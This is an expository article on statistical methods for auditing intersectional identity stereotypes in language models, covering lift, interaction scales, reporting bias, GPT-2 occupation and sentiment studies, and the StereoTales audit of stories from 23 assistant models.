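A general way to correct for how common a label is in the first place is to divide by its base rate. The result is called lift:

lift = P(b given a) / P(b)

A lift of 1 means that a does not change the probability of b. A lift of 3 means that b is three times as likely as usual given a, and a lift below 1 means that b is less likely than usual. The logarithm of lift is pointwise mutual information, which is 0 when there is no association.

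Lift has a useful symmetry. By definition, P(b given a) = P(a and b) / P(a). Putting this into the formula gives

lift = P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))

Swapping a and b leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so P(b given a) / P(b) equals P(a given b) / P(a). *CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) gives the same equation for pairs of words. It rearranges Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

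Suppose that a collection of text contains 1,000 descriptions of people, with these invented numbers:

| | Young | Not young | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not non-binary | 188 | 792 | 980 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the non-binary people, 60% are young, compared with 20% of everyone, so the lift is 3. Of the young people, 6% are non-binary, compared with 2% of everyone, so the lift is again 3. The 60% and 6% differ because there are far fewer non-binary people than young people, and lift removes that difference. The pointwise mutual information is about 1.1 in both directions.

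The matched contexts in the gender audit allow the same correction without measuring the base rate. Subtracting a label's log-probability after "testosterone" from its log-probability after "estrogen" gives the difference between two log-lifts, because the base rate cancels. However, the difference doesn't show whether either word raises the label above its base rate. "Estrogen" could seem to favour "transgender" only because "testosterone" lowers that label's probability more.

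### Why two prompts can disagree

The symmetry holds for counts from one collection of text, or for any single joint distribution (a set of probabilities covering every combination of a and b). It may not hold for a language model, because the model's probabilities after two different prompts need not come from the same joint distribution. For example, a model might make "young" three times as likely after "The non-binary person is" as after "The person is", but make "non-binary" only 1.5 times as likely after "The young person is".

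The reason depends on the type of model. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains that a causal model's predictions always fit one joint distribution over sequences of words, because the model builds each sequence in only one way, from left to right. But "The non-binary person is young" and "The young person is non-binary" are different sequences, so the model can assign them different probabilities and still be consistent.

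A masked model's predictions can be inconsistent even within a single sentence. Suppose a sentence has two words, each either "x" or "y". There are four possible sentences, and because their probabilities sum to 1, three of them determine the fourth. A masked model can predict the first word given each possible second word, and the second given each possible first word. Training can set these four probabilities separately, so they may not match any single joint distribution, which has only three free values.

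The probabilities that a masked language model assigns to words are often inconsistent with each other. Young and colleagues tested this with sets of four word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", placed in the same sentence. Each set has eight probabilities, two per pair, because each word can be predicted from the other. If these were consistent, any seven would determine the eighth. Across 7,431 sets, RoBERTa's eighth probability differed from the value implied by the other seven by a factor of about 2.2, or 0.8 on the log scale.

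Wagner and colleagues blanked out two neighbouring words and calculated the pair's probability twice, once filling in the left word first and once the right. The gap between the two log probabilities equals the pointwise mutual information in one direction minus that in the other. They tested 7 masked models and 11 causal or similar models. The gaps were not centred on zero for 16 of the 18 models on recent news articles, or for any of the 18 on Wikipedia text. In the masked models, the typical gap was close to zero but individual gaps varied widely, so a single pair of labels in a single sentence is poor evidence.

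Predictions in the two directions can differ, so agreement between them is informative. If "non-binary" raises the probability of "young" about as much as "young" raises the probability of "non-binary", in separate prompts, the result is less likely to come from the wording of one prompt. Hafner and colleagues did not run this check, since they predicted gender from sex characteristics but not the reverse.

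Disagreement between the two directions is harder to interpret, because a model may have learned a link in only one order. In what researchers call the reversal curse, a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to produce A when given B. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces this failure mainly to word order in the training data rather than to difficulty with the reversed relation. When the training data contained both orders, the models did almost equally well in both directions. A one-way link between identity labels could therefore be real if writers usually put the labels in that order.

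The reversed prompt also has to test the same relation as the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping A and B does not always produce a valid reversal. Someone could accept "Non-binary people are young" but reject "Young people are non-binary". Sentences about one person who has both identities are safer to reverse.

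Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable pretrained models came closer to obeying the theorem. In *Latent Coherence* (2026), seven frontier models still varied about 4.5-fold in how well their probabilities followed another basic law. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue, but that probabilities from separate conversations often break elementary rules. Asking a model to predict each label from the other is therefore a harder test in separate conversations than in the same one, where the experimenter may learn only that the model can make its answers match.

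### Gender in Black and Asian names

Links between race and gender can also distort how a model represents gender. In *Interdependencies of Gender and Race in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Jiang and Fellbaum (2020) analyzed BERT's embeddings of 52 first names, 13 each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They applied principal component analysis to all the names together, which finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation. The first direction mostly separated Black from white names. The second cleanly separated white men's names from white women's, but the names of Black men and Black women overlapped near the middle.

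They then extracted directions from smaller sets of words and calculated the cosines between them.

| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Gender from pronouns, gender from white names | 0.50 |
| Gender from pronouns, gender from Black names | −0.03 |
| Gender from white names, gender from Black names | −0.02 |
| Race from men's names, race from women's names | 0.55 |
| Gender from pronouns, race from men's names | 0.04 |
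| Gender from pronouns, race from women's names | −0.15 |

The direction that separates "he" from "she" thus resembles the main difference among white names but not the one among Black names. In the last row, Black women's names lie slightly further towards the male pronouns than white women's names do. Jiang and Fellbaum conclude that BERT treats "she" as a white woman by default and leaves Black women out.

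Principal component analysis finds the direction in which embeddings vary most. Among Black names, that direction might reflect how common the names are rather than their gender, so the method does not show that BERT's embeddings of these names lack gender information. Researchers can test for that information by training a classifier to predict gender from the embeddings.

*On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (Sancheti, An and Rudinger, 2024) tested whether a classifier could identify gender from the embeddings of first names in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. It used 80 names with strong real-world links to one race and one gender, and placed them in 30 film dialogues. The classifier identified gender correctly for 99.9% of White names, 96.4% of Black names and 80.5% of Hispanic names. For Asian names the figure was 53.3%, slightly below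 the 54.2% that always guessing the more common gender would achieve. The problem that Jiang and Fellbaum saw with Black names in BERT was therefore almost absent for Black names in this newer model, at least with this method, but it was severe for Asian names.

These accuracies are rough because there were only about 20 names per race, and the figure for Asian names varied by about 13 points depending on how the data was split. But the result fits Llama 2's predictions of whether two characters in a dialogue were a couple. It was more likely to predict a couple when one character had a man's name and the other a woman's. When both names were Asian, it identified 68% of the real couples, the lowest figure for any combination of races and close to the 71% it identified when the names were replaced by "X" and "Y".

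### Black with male, Asian with female

People also associate being Black with being male and being Asian with being female. *Race is Gendered* (Johnson, Freeman and Pauker, 2012) found that people sorted faces by sex more efficiently for Black men and Asian women than for Black women and Asian men.

Axt, Atwood and colleagues (2022), in *Asian Men and Black Women Hold Weaker Race–Gender Associations*, repeated the task with 1,071 Americans and tracked their mouse movements. A cursor that bends towards "Male" on its way to "Female" suggests that the person was drawn towards the wrong answer. White, Black, Hispanic and East Asian participants all showed the effect, which was significant in 14 of 16 tests. It was weaker among Black women and Asian men, whose own identities contradict the association. Axt and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern among East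 Asian participants in a second study in the United States and China. A different test, in which a face flashed up before a word such as "son" or "daughter", showed no association between race and gender, probably because participants reacted to the gender of the face and ignored its race.

Faces are an imperfect comparison for a language model because they may differ physically as well as in the stereotypes they evoke. Evidence from words is a closer comparison. Columbia Business School's *Gender and Race* describes research by Adam Galinsky in which people rated stereotypes about Black people as the most masculine, followed by those about white people and then those about Asian people.

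Text-trained models contain part of the association between race and masculinity. Bao and Gries (2024), in *Intersectional Race-Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, gave 12 BERT-type models sentences such as "Most ___ men are masculine" and compared the probabilities of "Asian" and "Black" in the blank. They compared each masculine phrase with a feminine opposite to cancel out the base rates of the two race words. Masculine phrases favoured "Black" over "Asian" in sentences about men (standardised difference 0.46) and people (0.27), but not in sentences about women (0.00). Three different sentence frames gave similar results. A test using only sentences about people would have missed this difference between men and women.

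The Llama 2 result does not contradict this. A classifier's failure to distinguish Asian men's names from Asian women's shows that the model does not separate them, but not whether the model treats both as feminine.

### Mentioning what departs from the default

A link between labels in text may reflect when writers mention an identity rather than what they believe about the people who have it. For example, writers mention green bananas more often than yellow ones because readers already assume that bananas are yellow. Linguists call this reporting bias. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025) apply the idea to people in *Introducing MARB*. They point to a photo caption that describes one child as "a little girl" and another as "an Asian girl", as if the writer considered white girls the default.

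The study began with 20 billion words of online news. The table shows how often each race word came before "woman" or "man" per 100,000 uses of that noun. The ratios are calculated from the study's figures.

| Race word | Before "woman" | Before "man" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 130 | 46 | 2.8 |
| Black | 1,600 | 1,300 | 1.2 |
| Hispanic | 23 | 18 | 1.3 |
| White | 480 | 530 | 0.9 |
| Native American | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |

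News writers named a woman's race more often than a man's, except when she was white. One would expect this if writers treat white people and men as the default, and if being a woman already makes a person seem worth describing further.

Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez built MARB, a test set of 28,500 real sentences containing "a person", "a woman" or "a man". They added a label to each sentence, changing "a woman" to "an Asian woman", for example, and measured how much less likely the sentence became under the model. In BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, every race label made sentences less likely on average, but the drop was smaller for women than for men, and this gap was especially large for "Asian". Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma showed a similar difference between women and men for labels of sexuality and gender identity. In Mistral, the difference was largest for "bisexual", "cisgender" and "transgender".

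One weakness is that the comparison uses different sentences for women and men. If the sentences about women are more often on topics where race comes up, the topic could cause some of the gap. Swapping "woman" and "man" within the same sentences would remove this problem.

The two-direction check cannot distinguish reporting bias from a stereotype. If writers mention "Asian" more often beside "woman", then "woman" is also more common beside "Asian", and the lift is high both ways. To tell them apart, researchers would have to remove the effect of writers choosing whether to mention race at all. A rough way to do this with the news figures is to compare only phrases that name a race. "Asian" makes up 5.7% of these phrases for women and 2.4% for men. A general habit of mentioning women's race more often would raise the counts of all race words in the same proportion and leave these shares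 equal, so it cannot explain the extra link between "Asian" and "woman". Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez suggest that writers may sexualise Asian women, in which case a stereotype would be influencing what they report.

Surnames offer a cleaner test for models than explicit race labels, because news stories give people's surnames whether or not the writer finds their ancestry notable. If a model assigned a higher probability to "she" after Asian surnames than after others, writers' choices about when to mention race would be an unlikely cause, although the difference might still reflect who appears in the news.

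Reporting bias could also explain the most troubling result in the gender audit. Hafner and colleagues gave the models contexts such as "The person who is nonbinary has" and measured the probabilities of 40 mental and 70 physical illnesses, using "a man" for comparison. The transgender and non-binary labels consistently raised the probabilities of mental illnesses more than those of physical ones, and body dysmorphia was often among the illnesses they raised most. The models may have learned that these people are ill, or writers may tend to mention that someone is transgender when the subject is already medicine or mental health, while using "a man" in texts on any subject. The audit left out "cisgender", and adding it would help to distinguish these explanations. Writers also use that word mainly when gender identity is the subject, so if it also raised the probabilities of mental illnesses,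 the topic of the text would be the more likely cause.

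## Jobs and sentiment in GPT-2's sentences about combined identities

Researchers can also let a model write freely about people and count what it writes. Two studies from 2021 did this with GPT-2 and similar models, which were small and had not been trained further to act as assistants. Newer models have long since replaced them, so the results are mainly of historical interest, and researchers have since collected stories from current models. But both studies had to decide when a combination of identities differs from the sum of its parts, which is still difficult.

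### Completing "The woman works as a"

In *How True is GPT-2?*, later published as *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2 complete sentences that began "The [label] [man or woman] works as a". They used the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it was the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The labels covered four ethnicities, five religions, two sexualities and two political affiliations. Including "man" and "woman" without a label, there were 28 openings, and the researchers generated 7,000 sentences from each.

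Another 200,000 sentences began with popular first names, 20 men's and 20 women's from each of five parts of the world, which brought the total to 396,000. A second program picked out the job titles. The researchers dropped the sentences in which it found none, which were 10.6% of those with labels and 19.6% of those with names.

The table gives the three most common jobs for some of the groups.

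| Label | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| None | waitress 14%, nurse 11%, maid 6% | security guard 8%, manager 5%, waiter 4% |
| Black | waitress 18%, nurse 10%, maid 7% | security guard 8%, waiter 7%, bartender 5% |
| Muslim | waitress 16%, maid 14%, nurse 8% | waiter 11%, security guard 6%, janitor 6% |
| Buddhist | nurse 12%, waitress 11%, maid 9% | teacher 6%, janitor 5%, waiter 5% |
| Liberal | waitress 12%, nurse 8%, writer 7% | writer 10%, journalist 8%, lawyer 8% |
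| African first name | writer 10%, consultant 8%, journalist 5% | writer 9%, consultant 8%, journalist 7% |

GPT-2 gave women a narrower range of jobs than men. Eight jobs made up half of the women's total, compared with 16 for men. Adding a label changed the men's most common jobs more than the women's. First names had much less effect than labels, and men and women with African names got nearly the same jobs. One reason may be that sentences with a first name and a job often come from short author biographies, which would also explain why writer and consultant came up so often.

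"Prostitute" was among the five most common jobs for Black women (5%), Christian women (6%) and Jewish women (5%), but not for Asian, Hispanic or white women. The row for Black women can easily look like an intersectional stereotype if it is read without the rows for religious groups.

### What an interaction coefficient measures

To separate the effects of gender and the other label, Kirk and colleagues fitted 262 logistic regressions, one for each common job within each type of label except first names. Logistic regression works with the odds of an outcome, which are its probability p divided by 1 − p, and adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds:

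log-odds of the job = β₀ + β₁ × woman + γ × label + δ × (woman × label)

"Woman" and "label" are 1 when the opening contains them and 0 otherwise. β₀ is therefore the log-odds for "man" without a label, β₁ is the change in log-odds from "man" to "woman", and γ is the change from "man" to, for example, "liberal man". The interaction coefficient δ is how much the change from "man" to "liberal woman" differs from the sum of β₁ and γ, so it is 0 when the two changes simply add up.

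"Writer" is a convenient example because it was among the five most common jobs for liberal and conservative men and women. The calculation below starts from "conservative man" instead of "man" with no other label.

| Opening | Share who are writers | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative man | 5% | −2.94 |
| Conservative woman | 5% | −2.94 |
| Liberal man | 10% | −2.20 |
| Liberal woman | 7% | −2.59 |

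Gender makes no difference among conservatives, and being liberal raises the log-odds for men from −2.94 to −2.20, so the additive prediction for a liberal woman is also −2.20, or 10%. Her actual log-odds are −2.59, which makes the interaction −0.39. Her odds of being a writer are therefore about a third lower than the separate effects predict. "Liberal" roughly doubles the odds for a man but multiplies them by only 1.4 for a woman. Because these shares are rounded to whole percentages, the true coefficient could be anywhere between about −0.05 and −0.73.

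In the regressions, the coefficient for "woman" was significant in 59% to 71% of jobs, depending on the type of label. The interactions were significant less often, from 16% of jobs for white women to 38% for Hispanic women. About 5% would be significant by chance.

Kirk and colleagues concluded that interactions are highly relevant to the jobs GPT-2 names. But adding the interactions to the regressions improved a common measure of fit by only 0.4 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 for adding gender. With almost 7,000 sentences per opening, even modest interactions are statistically significant. For example, if a job had a share of about 5% in all four groups, an interaction that changed the odds by a quarter would be significant.

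Generating more sentences would also not show whether an interaction holds with different wording, because every label went into the same template. For sexuality, the label was "gay" for men and "lesbian" for women, so the interaction between gender and sexuality includes any difference between the two words.

### GPT-2's workforce and the American one

Kirk and colleagues also compared the jobs GPT-2 assigned to people with American labour statistics for 2019. For each job, they calculated the share of workers who would come from each combination of gender and ethnicity. Because they had generated the same number of sentences for every group, they weighted the results by each group's share of the real workforce.

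By this measure, GPT-2's sentences showed jobs as less segregated by gender than they are. They overstated women's share by an average of 8.7 percentage points in jobs where women hold under a quarter of the posts, and understated it by an average of 6.5 points in jobs where women hold over three quarters.

Starting from a group instead of a job gives the opposite impression. GPT-2 put 41% of women into their five most common jobs, compared with 17% in reality. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%. GPT-2 made 16% of Hispanic women waitresses, when the real share was about 3%.

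Both results can be true. If a model generates "nurse" three times too often for both women and men, the share of its nurses who are women will still be correct.

The comparison is less informative about combined identities. The labour statistics did not break ethnic groups down by gender, so the researchers assumed that women made up the same percentage of every ethnic group. Their benchmark for Black women therefore combines separate figures for women and for Black workers, and cannot reflect any interaction between gender and ethnicity in the real workforce.

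They also reported that GPT-2 was especially accurate for Asian and Black workers, based on small average squared errors. But these groups hold a small share of most jobs, which leaves less room for large errors. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the jobs and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was lower for Black workers (0.50) and Asian workers (0.43) than for white workers (0.66).

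### Whether a model should mirror the world or correct for it

Kirk and colleagues thought it clear that a language model should not exaggerate existing inequalities, but they left open whether it should reflect or correct for them.

Accuracy is the main argument for having a model reflect real differences in who holds which jobs. Someone planning nurse training needs a model that has learned that most nurses are women. A model that evened out the figures would misinform this person, and could hide the inequality from people who want to reduce it. Correcting the figures also requires someone to choose a target. The right target is less obvious for combined identities, such as the share of plumbers who should be Buddhist women, than for gender alone, where equal numbers may seem an obvious choice.

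The argument for correcting the model is that employment figures partly reflect past discrimination. A model that perfectly matched the pre-1970 workforce of the General Motors plant in Crenshaw's example would have assigned Black women a low probability of being production workers, and software built on it might have helped keep them out. Kirk and colleagues warn that a hiring system could judge applicants' suitability by the jobs it associates with their group.

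Making a model mirror the world is also difficult, because developers would have to choose a country and a year, and the researchers found no comparable figures for religion, sexuality or politics. Even a model with the right probabilities can exaggerate real differences. If 60% of the people in a job are women and the model always picks the more likely gender, everyone it describes in that job will be a woman.

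The best answer depends on the task. A model asked what share of nurses are women should give the true figure. A model judging whether a particular woman would make a good plumber should consider her skills, not how many plumbers are women. Completing "The woman works as a" does neither, and writers could reasonably want different completions depending on whether they want a varied cast of characters or a typical town.

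GPT-2's shift towards equality was probably unintended. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people write more about exceptions, such as men who are nurses, so the training text may contain too many of them. This would be another case of reporting bias.

### Sentiment towards people with three labels

Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues studied gender, religion and disability together in *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021). They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-Neo (up to 2.7 billion parameters), an open imitation of GPT-3. They combined four gender terms, seven options for religion and ten for disability, including the neutral "person" and blanks, to make 280 prompts, such as "A disabled Muslim man" and "An atheist woman with OCD". Each model generated 100 sentences per prompt.

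A classifier then scored each sentence from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). It was built for only two classes, so it gave some neutral sentences very negative scores. The overall average was only 0.28, so the scores are more useful for comparing labels than for judging how hostile the models were.

For each label, the researchers averaged the scores of all sentences whose prompts contained it. Among the religion labels, "Muslim" had the lowest average, at 0.21, and "Buddhist" the highest, at 0.37. "Disabled" had the lowest average among the disability labels, at 0.22. Among the gender labels, "man" averaged 0.22, "woman" 0.26, "transgender person" 0.31 and "person" 0.32.

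They then found that 19 of the prompts with three labels (8.8%) scored significantly below the average for each of their labels. For each of these prompts, they reported the difference between its score and the mean of its three label averages. The table shows five of the 19, with an additive prediction that is not in the paper.

| Prompt | Averages for gender, disability, religion | Mean of the three | Additive prediction | Actual score |
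|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disabled Muslim man | 0.22, 0.22, 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| A blind Muslim man | 0.22, 0.27, 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| A disabled Muslim woman | 0.26, 0.22, 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| A disabled Christian woman | 0.26, 0.22, 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| A blind Hindu woman | 0.26, 0.27, 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The score for "a disabled Muslim man" shows no sign of an interaction between the labels. "Man" and "disabled" are each 0.06 below the overall average of 0.28, and "Muslim" is 0.07 below it. If these effects simply add up, the combined score should be 0.19 below average, or 0.09, and the actual score was 0.10. The score is also 0.12 below the mean of the three labels' scores, but that gap isn't evidence of an intersectional effect, because a mean averages the labels' effects instead of adding them.

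The same thing happens whenever all three labels are below average. If their effects relative to the overall average m are a, b and c, the mean of the parts is m + (a + b + c)/3 and the additive prediction is m + a + b + c, which is always lower when all three effects are negative. The prediction may also be lower than each of the three label averages, as it is for the disabled Muslim man, so even the stricter comparison does not test for an interaction.

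Across the 19 prompts, the actual scores averaged 0.09 below the mean of the parts but only 0.02 below the additive prediction. Rounding could account for a difference of 0.02 in any one row, and the prompts were listed because they scored low, so chance probably lowered some of the scores too. The separate effects of the labels therefore account for most of the reported gap. Other researchers have since tested combinations directly against an additive prediction in an audit with 10,000 Indian personas.

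"A blind Hindu woman" is the clearest exception, scoring 0.06 below the prediction. Magee and colleagues identified this prompt and "A deaf Hindu woman" as the only two that also scored below every pair of their labels. These may be real interactions, but they are only two of more than two hundred combinations.

The prompts' wording strongly affected some of the results. When the researchers put "Once upon a time" before the prompts in the smallest GPT-2, the average score rose from 0.26 to 0.41, and "man" went from the lowest-scoring gender term to the highest. They suspect that "man" on its own leads the models towards news reports, which often contain bad news. "Muslim" still scored lowest among the religions and "Buddhist" highest, so those differences are less likely to be artefacts of the prompts.

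An additive sentiment score can also hide how a model treats a combination. Magee and colleagues found that the most prominent words in the sentences about a blind Muslim man were about police, attacks, arrests and mosques, and none concerned blindness. His religion seems to have outweighed his disability, much as one identity dominated the survey predictions that Rennard and Xypolopoulos studied.

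### Effects that add on one scale but not on another

The additive predictions for sentiment are sums of scores, while the regressions on jobs add log-odds. GPT-2's figures for "teacher" show how much this choice of scale can matter.

| Opening | Share who are teachers | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish man | 4% | −3.18 |
| Jewish woman | 6% | −2.75 |
| Buddhist man | 6% | −2.75 |
| Buddhist woman | 8% | −2.44 |

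In percentages, being a woman adds 2 points and being Buddhist instead of Jewish adds 2 points, so the prediction for a Buddhist woman is 8%, which matches the actual figure. On the log-odds scale, adding the effects predicts about −2.33, or 8.9%, so the actual 8% gives an interaction of −0.12. This interaction is too small to matter much, but it comes entirely from the choice of scale.

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the formulas for both scales. Let p₀₀ be the probability with neither factor, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the probabilities with one, and p₁₁ the probability with both:

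interaction in probabilities = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

interaction in odds = (odds₁₁ × odds₀₀) / (odds₁₀ × odds₀₁)

When there is no interaction, the first is 0 and the second is 1. The logarithm of the second is the coefficient δ in the logistic regression.

With larger effects, the two can have opposite signs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a job's share is 10% with neither label, 20% with one and 30% with the other. Adding probabilities predicts 40% for the combination, and adding log-odds predicts 49%. If the actual figure is 45%, a researcher who adds probabilities could report that the combination makes the job more likely than predicted, while one who adds log-odds could report that it makes the job less likely than predicted.

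According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. So if gender and religion both change how often GPT-2 names a job, they must interact on at least one of these scales, and a researcher could find that interaction by choosing the scale after seeing the results.

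Kirk and colleagues reported the share of interactions that were significant in log-odds, and that share might be higher or lower for probabilities. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) explains that researchers interested in probabilities can model them directly or recombine the logistic estimates. Researchers can also publish the percentage for each of the four groups so that readers can calculate the interaction on either scale.

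## Identity pairings in 650,000 stories from 23 models

GPT-2's sentences about people rarely contained more than a job or a mood. A short story can give its main character an age, a family, a home and a religion, so it may contain pairings that no researcher thought to test. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne et al., 2026) collected about 650,000 such stories in ten languages from 23 models. All 23 models were assistants, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the associations in their stories either survived post-training or came from it. The counts below describe only the versions tested, and developers have since released successors.

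### One fixed attribute per story

The researchers prompted each model to write stories of about 200 words, each about a person in one of 36 situations, such as attending a cooking class, applying for food stamps or going to jail. Each prompt also specified one attribute of the main character, such as being Jewish, non-binary or over 65. The researchers used 79 values of 19 attributes, including age, gender, religion, sexual orientation, income and professional field. Combining these values with the 36 situations gave 2,844 prompts per language, and the researchers ran each prompt once on each model. Native speakers translated the prompts from English.

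Three smaller models then labeled every story with a value for each of the 19 attributes, or "unknown" if the story gave no clear evidence. The researchers used the majority label and recorded "unknown" when there was no majority.

The prompt included an instruction to reveal details of the character's background, with suggestions such as sexual orientation, ethnicity, religion and immigration status. This should reduce reporting bias. But someone who just asks an assistant for a story may get a character with no stated religion, so the pairings could be rarer in everyday use.

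Many of the 19 attributes, such as housing and education, are not identities in the usual sense, so only some of the study's associations are identity pairings. Race is not one of the attributes, and the nearest one, region of origin, puts Black and white Americans in the same group.

### From a table of counts to a pairing

For each model and each pair of attributes, the researchers made a contingency table of how often each imposed value occurs with each value the model supplied. This invented example has 30 stories per gender and, for simplicity, only two kinds of job.

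| Imposed gender | Creative job | Other job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Woman | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Non-binary | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 21 | 69 | 90 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least this unusual if gender had no effect on jobs. A large table has too many possible arrangements to list, so the researchers estimated the probability from random arrangements. They also corrected for the number of tables they tested with the same imposed attribute.

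A significant result can still be a weak link, so they measured its strength with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect one):

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of stories and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. To get χ², one squares the gap between each count and the count expected if gender made no difference, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. With 21 creative jobs among 90 characters, the expected count is 7 per gender. The non-binary characters with creative jobs contribute (15 − 7)² / 7, or about 9.1, and all six cells together give 17.9, so V is about 0.45. Chance alone pushes V above 0 in small tables, and the correction the researchers used lowers it to 0.42. They kept a table if V reached 0.3 / √(k − 1), which is 0.3 here.

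They compared each cell with the rest of its table to find out which pairs of values were responsible. In the example, 15 of the 30 non-binary characters have creative jobs, compared with 6 of the 60 others. A one-sided Fisher test, which looks only for an excess, gives a p-value of about 0.00005. Testing every cell makes false positives more likely, so they applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which remains valid when the cells depend on one another. With six cells, the smallest p-value is significant if it is below about 0.0034.

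Finally, they required a lift of at least 2, meaning the imposed value had to make the other value at least twice as likely as it was in the table overall. In the example, the lift is 50% divided by 23%, or 2.1, so the pairing counts.

This last requirement is stricter than it looks because the overall rate includes the group being tested. With three genders and an equal number of stories for each, the lift cannot exceed 3, and it reaches 2 only if one gender's rate is at least twice the other two rates combined. If 15% of the women were administrative assistants, compared with 4% of the men and 4% of the non-binary people, the lift would be 1.96 and the pairing would not count. In the study, "woman" led to administrative work in only 3 of the 23 models, perhaps partly because of this threshold.

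For attributes with two values, such as immigrant and citizen, the ceiling is 2. A pairing that starts from "immigrant", "transgender" or "disabled" can pass only if the paired trait almost never appears with the opposite value, or if the group has fewer readable stories than its opposite. Common traits have a similar problem, because if more than half of all characters are immigrants, that share cannot double.

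Le Jeune and colleagues dropped the lift requirement when they tested each language separately, because lift depends on how common a group is in that language's stories. In the list they published online, "Muslim" led to "immigrant" in all ten languages, with a lift of 1.6, and "transgender" led to "homosexual" in all ten, with a lift of 1.7. Neither is among the harmful pairings in the main results, so a pairing's absence from those results is weak evidence that models have not learned it.

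### Pairings that many models share

The study found 784 associations with all languages pooled, and separate tests for each language brought the total to 1,580. Human raters judged 118 of the 784 to be harmful. Each model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) of these harmful associations, along with about 200 that the raters considered benign. A reader would rarely notice an association from a single story, since one Jewish banker or one non-binary painter is not unusual.

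The table gives some of the harmful associations that involve identities. The last column comes from the separate language tests, without the lift requirement.

| Imposed | Supplied by the model | Models (of 23) | Lift | Languages (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Creative job | 23 | 2.9 | 10 |
| Conservative | Aged 65 or over | 22 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Christian | From sub-Saharan Africa | 18 | 3.4 | 6 |
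| High income | Jewish | 10 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Non-binary | Bisexual | 10 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Progressive | Non-binary | 10 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Asexual | From East Asia | 1 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Adolescent | Muslim | 1 | 2.2 | 9 |

The lift for non-binary people and creative jobs is close to its maximum of 3. If the extractors could identify jobs equally often for each gender, nearly all the characters with creative jobs in those stories were non-binary.

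According to the paper's main text, 25% of the harmful associations appeared in at least half the models, but the published list shows 24 of 118, or 20%. Six associations appeared in all 23 models. They link low education with manual work (in both directions), low income with low education, poor health with disability, conservative views with retirement, and non-binary people with creative jobs.

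Le Jeune and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that models inherit the associations from similar training data. That is plausible, but the overlap could also come from quirks in the prompts or the three extractors, which were the same for all 23 models. The main results come from a single template. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the results do not show how much the answers would change in a repeated run.

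Larger models did no better at avoiding harmful associations. The median number was 34 for small models, 30 for medium ones and 33 for large ones. Models that people rated more highly in a public ranking of chatbots tended to produce slightly more (a rank correlation of 0.48 across 21 models). Capable models may stereotype more, or they may write more detailed stories, which would give the extractors more to find.

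### Pairings that appear in both directions

A pairing is more convincing if separate prompts produce it in both directions. High income led to "Jewish" in ten models, but "Jewish" did not lead to high income in the pooled results for any model, and did so in only one language when each language was tested separately. Ten of the harmful pairings appear in both directions. The table shows seven of them, and the other three link illiteracy with farming, illiteracy with manual work, and poor health with disability.

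| A and B | A imposed: models, lift | B imposed: models, lift |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work and basic education | 23, 4.7 | 23, 2.7 |
| Non-binary and creative job | 23, 2.9 | 4, 5.8 |
| Conservative and retired | 23, 2.7 | 9, 2.8 |
| Business, finance or law and Jewish | 12, 8.8 | 9, 2.4 |
| Christian and basic education | 12, 2.7 | 2, 2.2 |
| Divorced or separated and bisexual | 11, 5.7 | 4, 2.3 |
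| Administrative work and woman | 6, 2.4 | 3, 2.5 |

According to the paper's main text, "Jewish" led to finance in 12 models, but the appendix lists 9 models for that direction and 12 for the reverse, from finance to "Jewish".

The lifts of 8.8 and 2.4 for this pairing come from different sets of stories, so the gap between them does not mean that the link runs mainly one way. Lift is symmetric within one set of counts, but a smaller base rate allows a larger lift. When the prompts impose religion, about a sixth of the characters are Jewish by design. When they impose a profession, the prompts leave religion to the model, and a lift of 8.8 is possible only if no more than about 11% of the characters with a known religion are Jewish.

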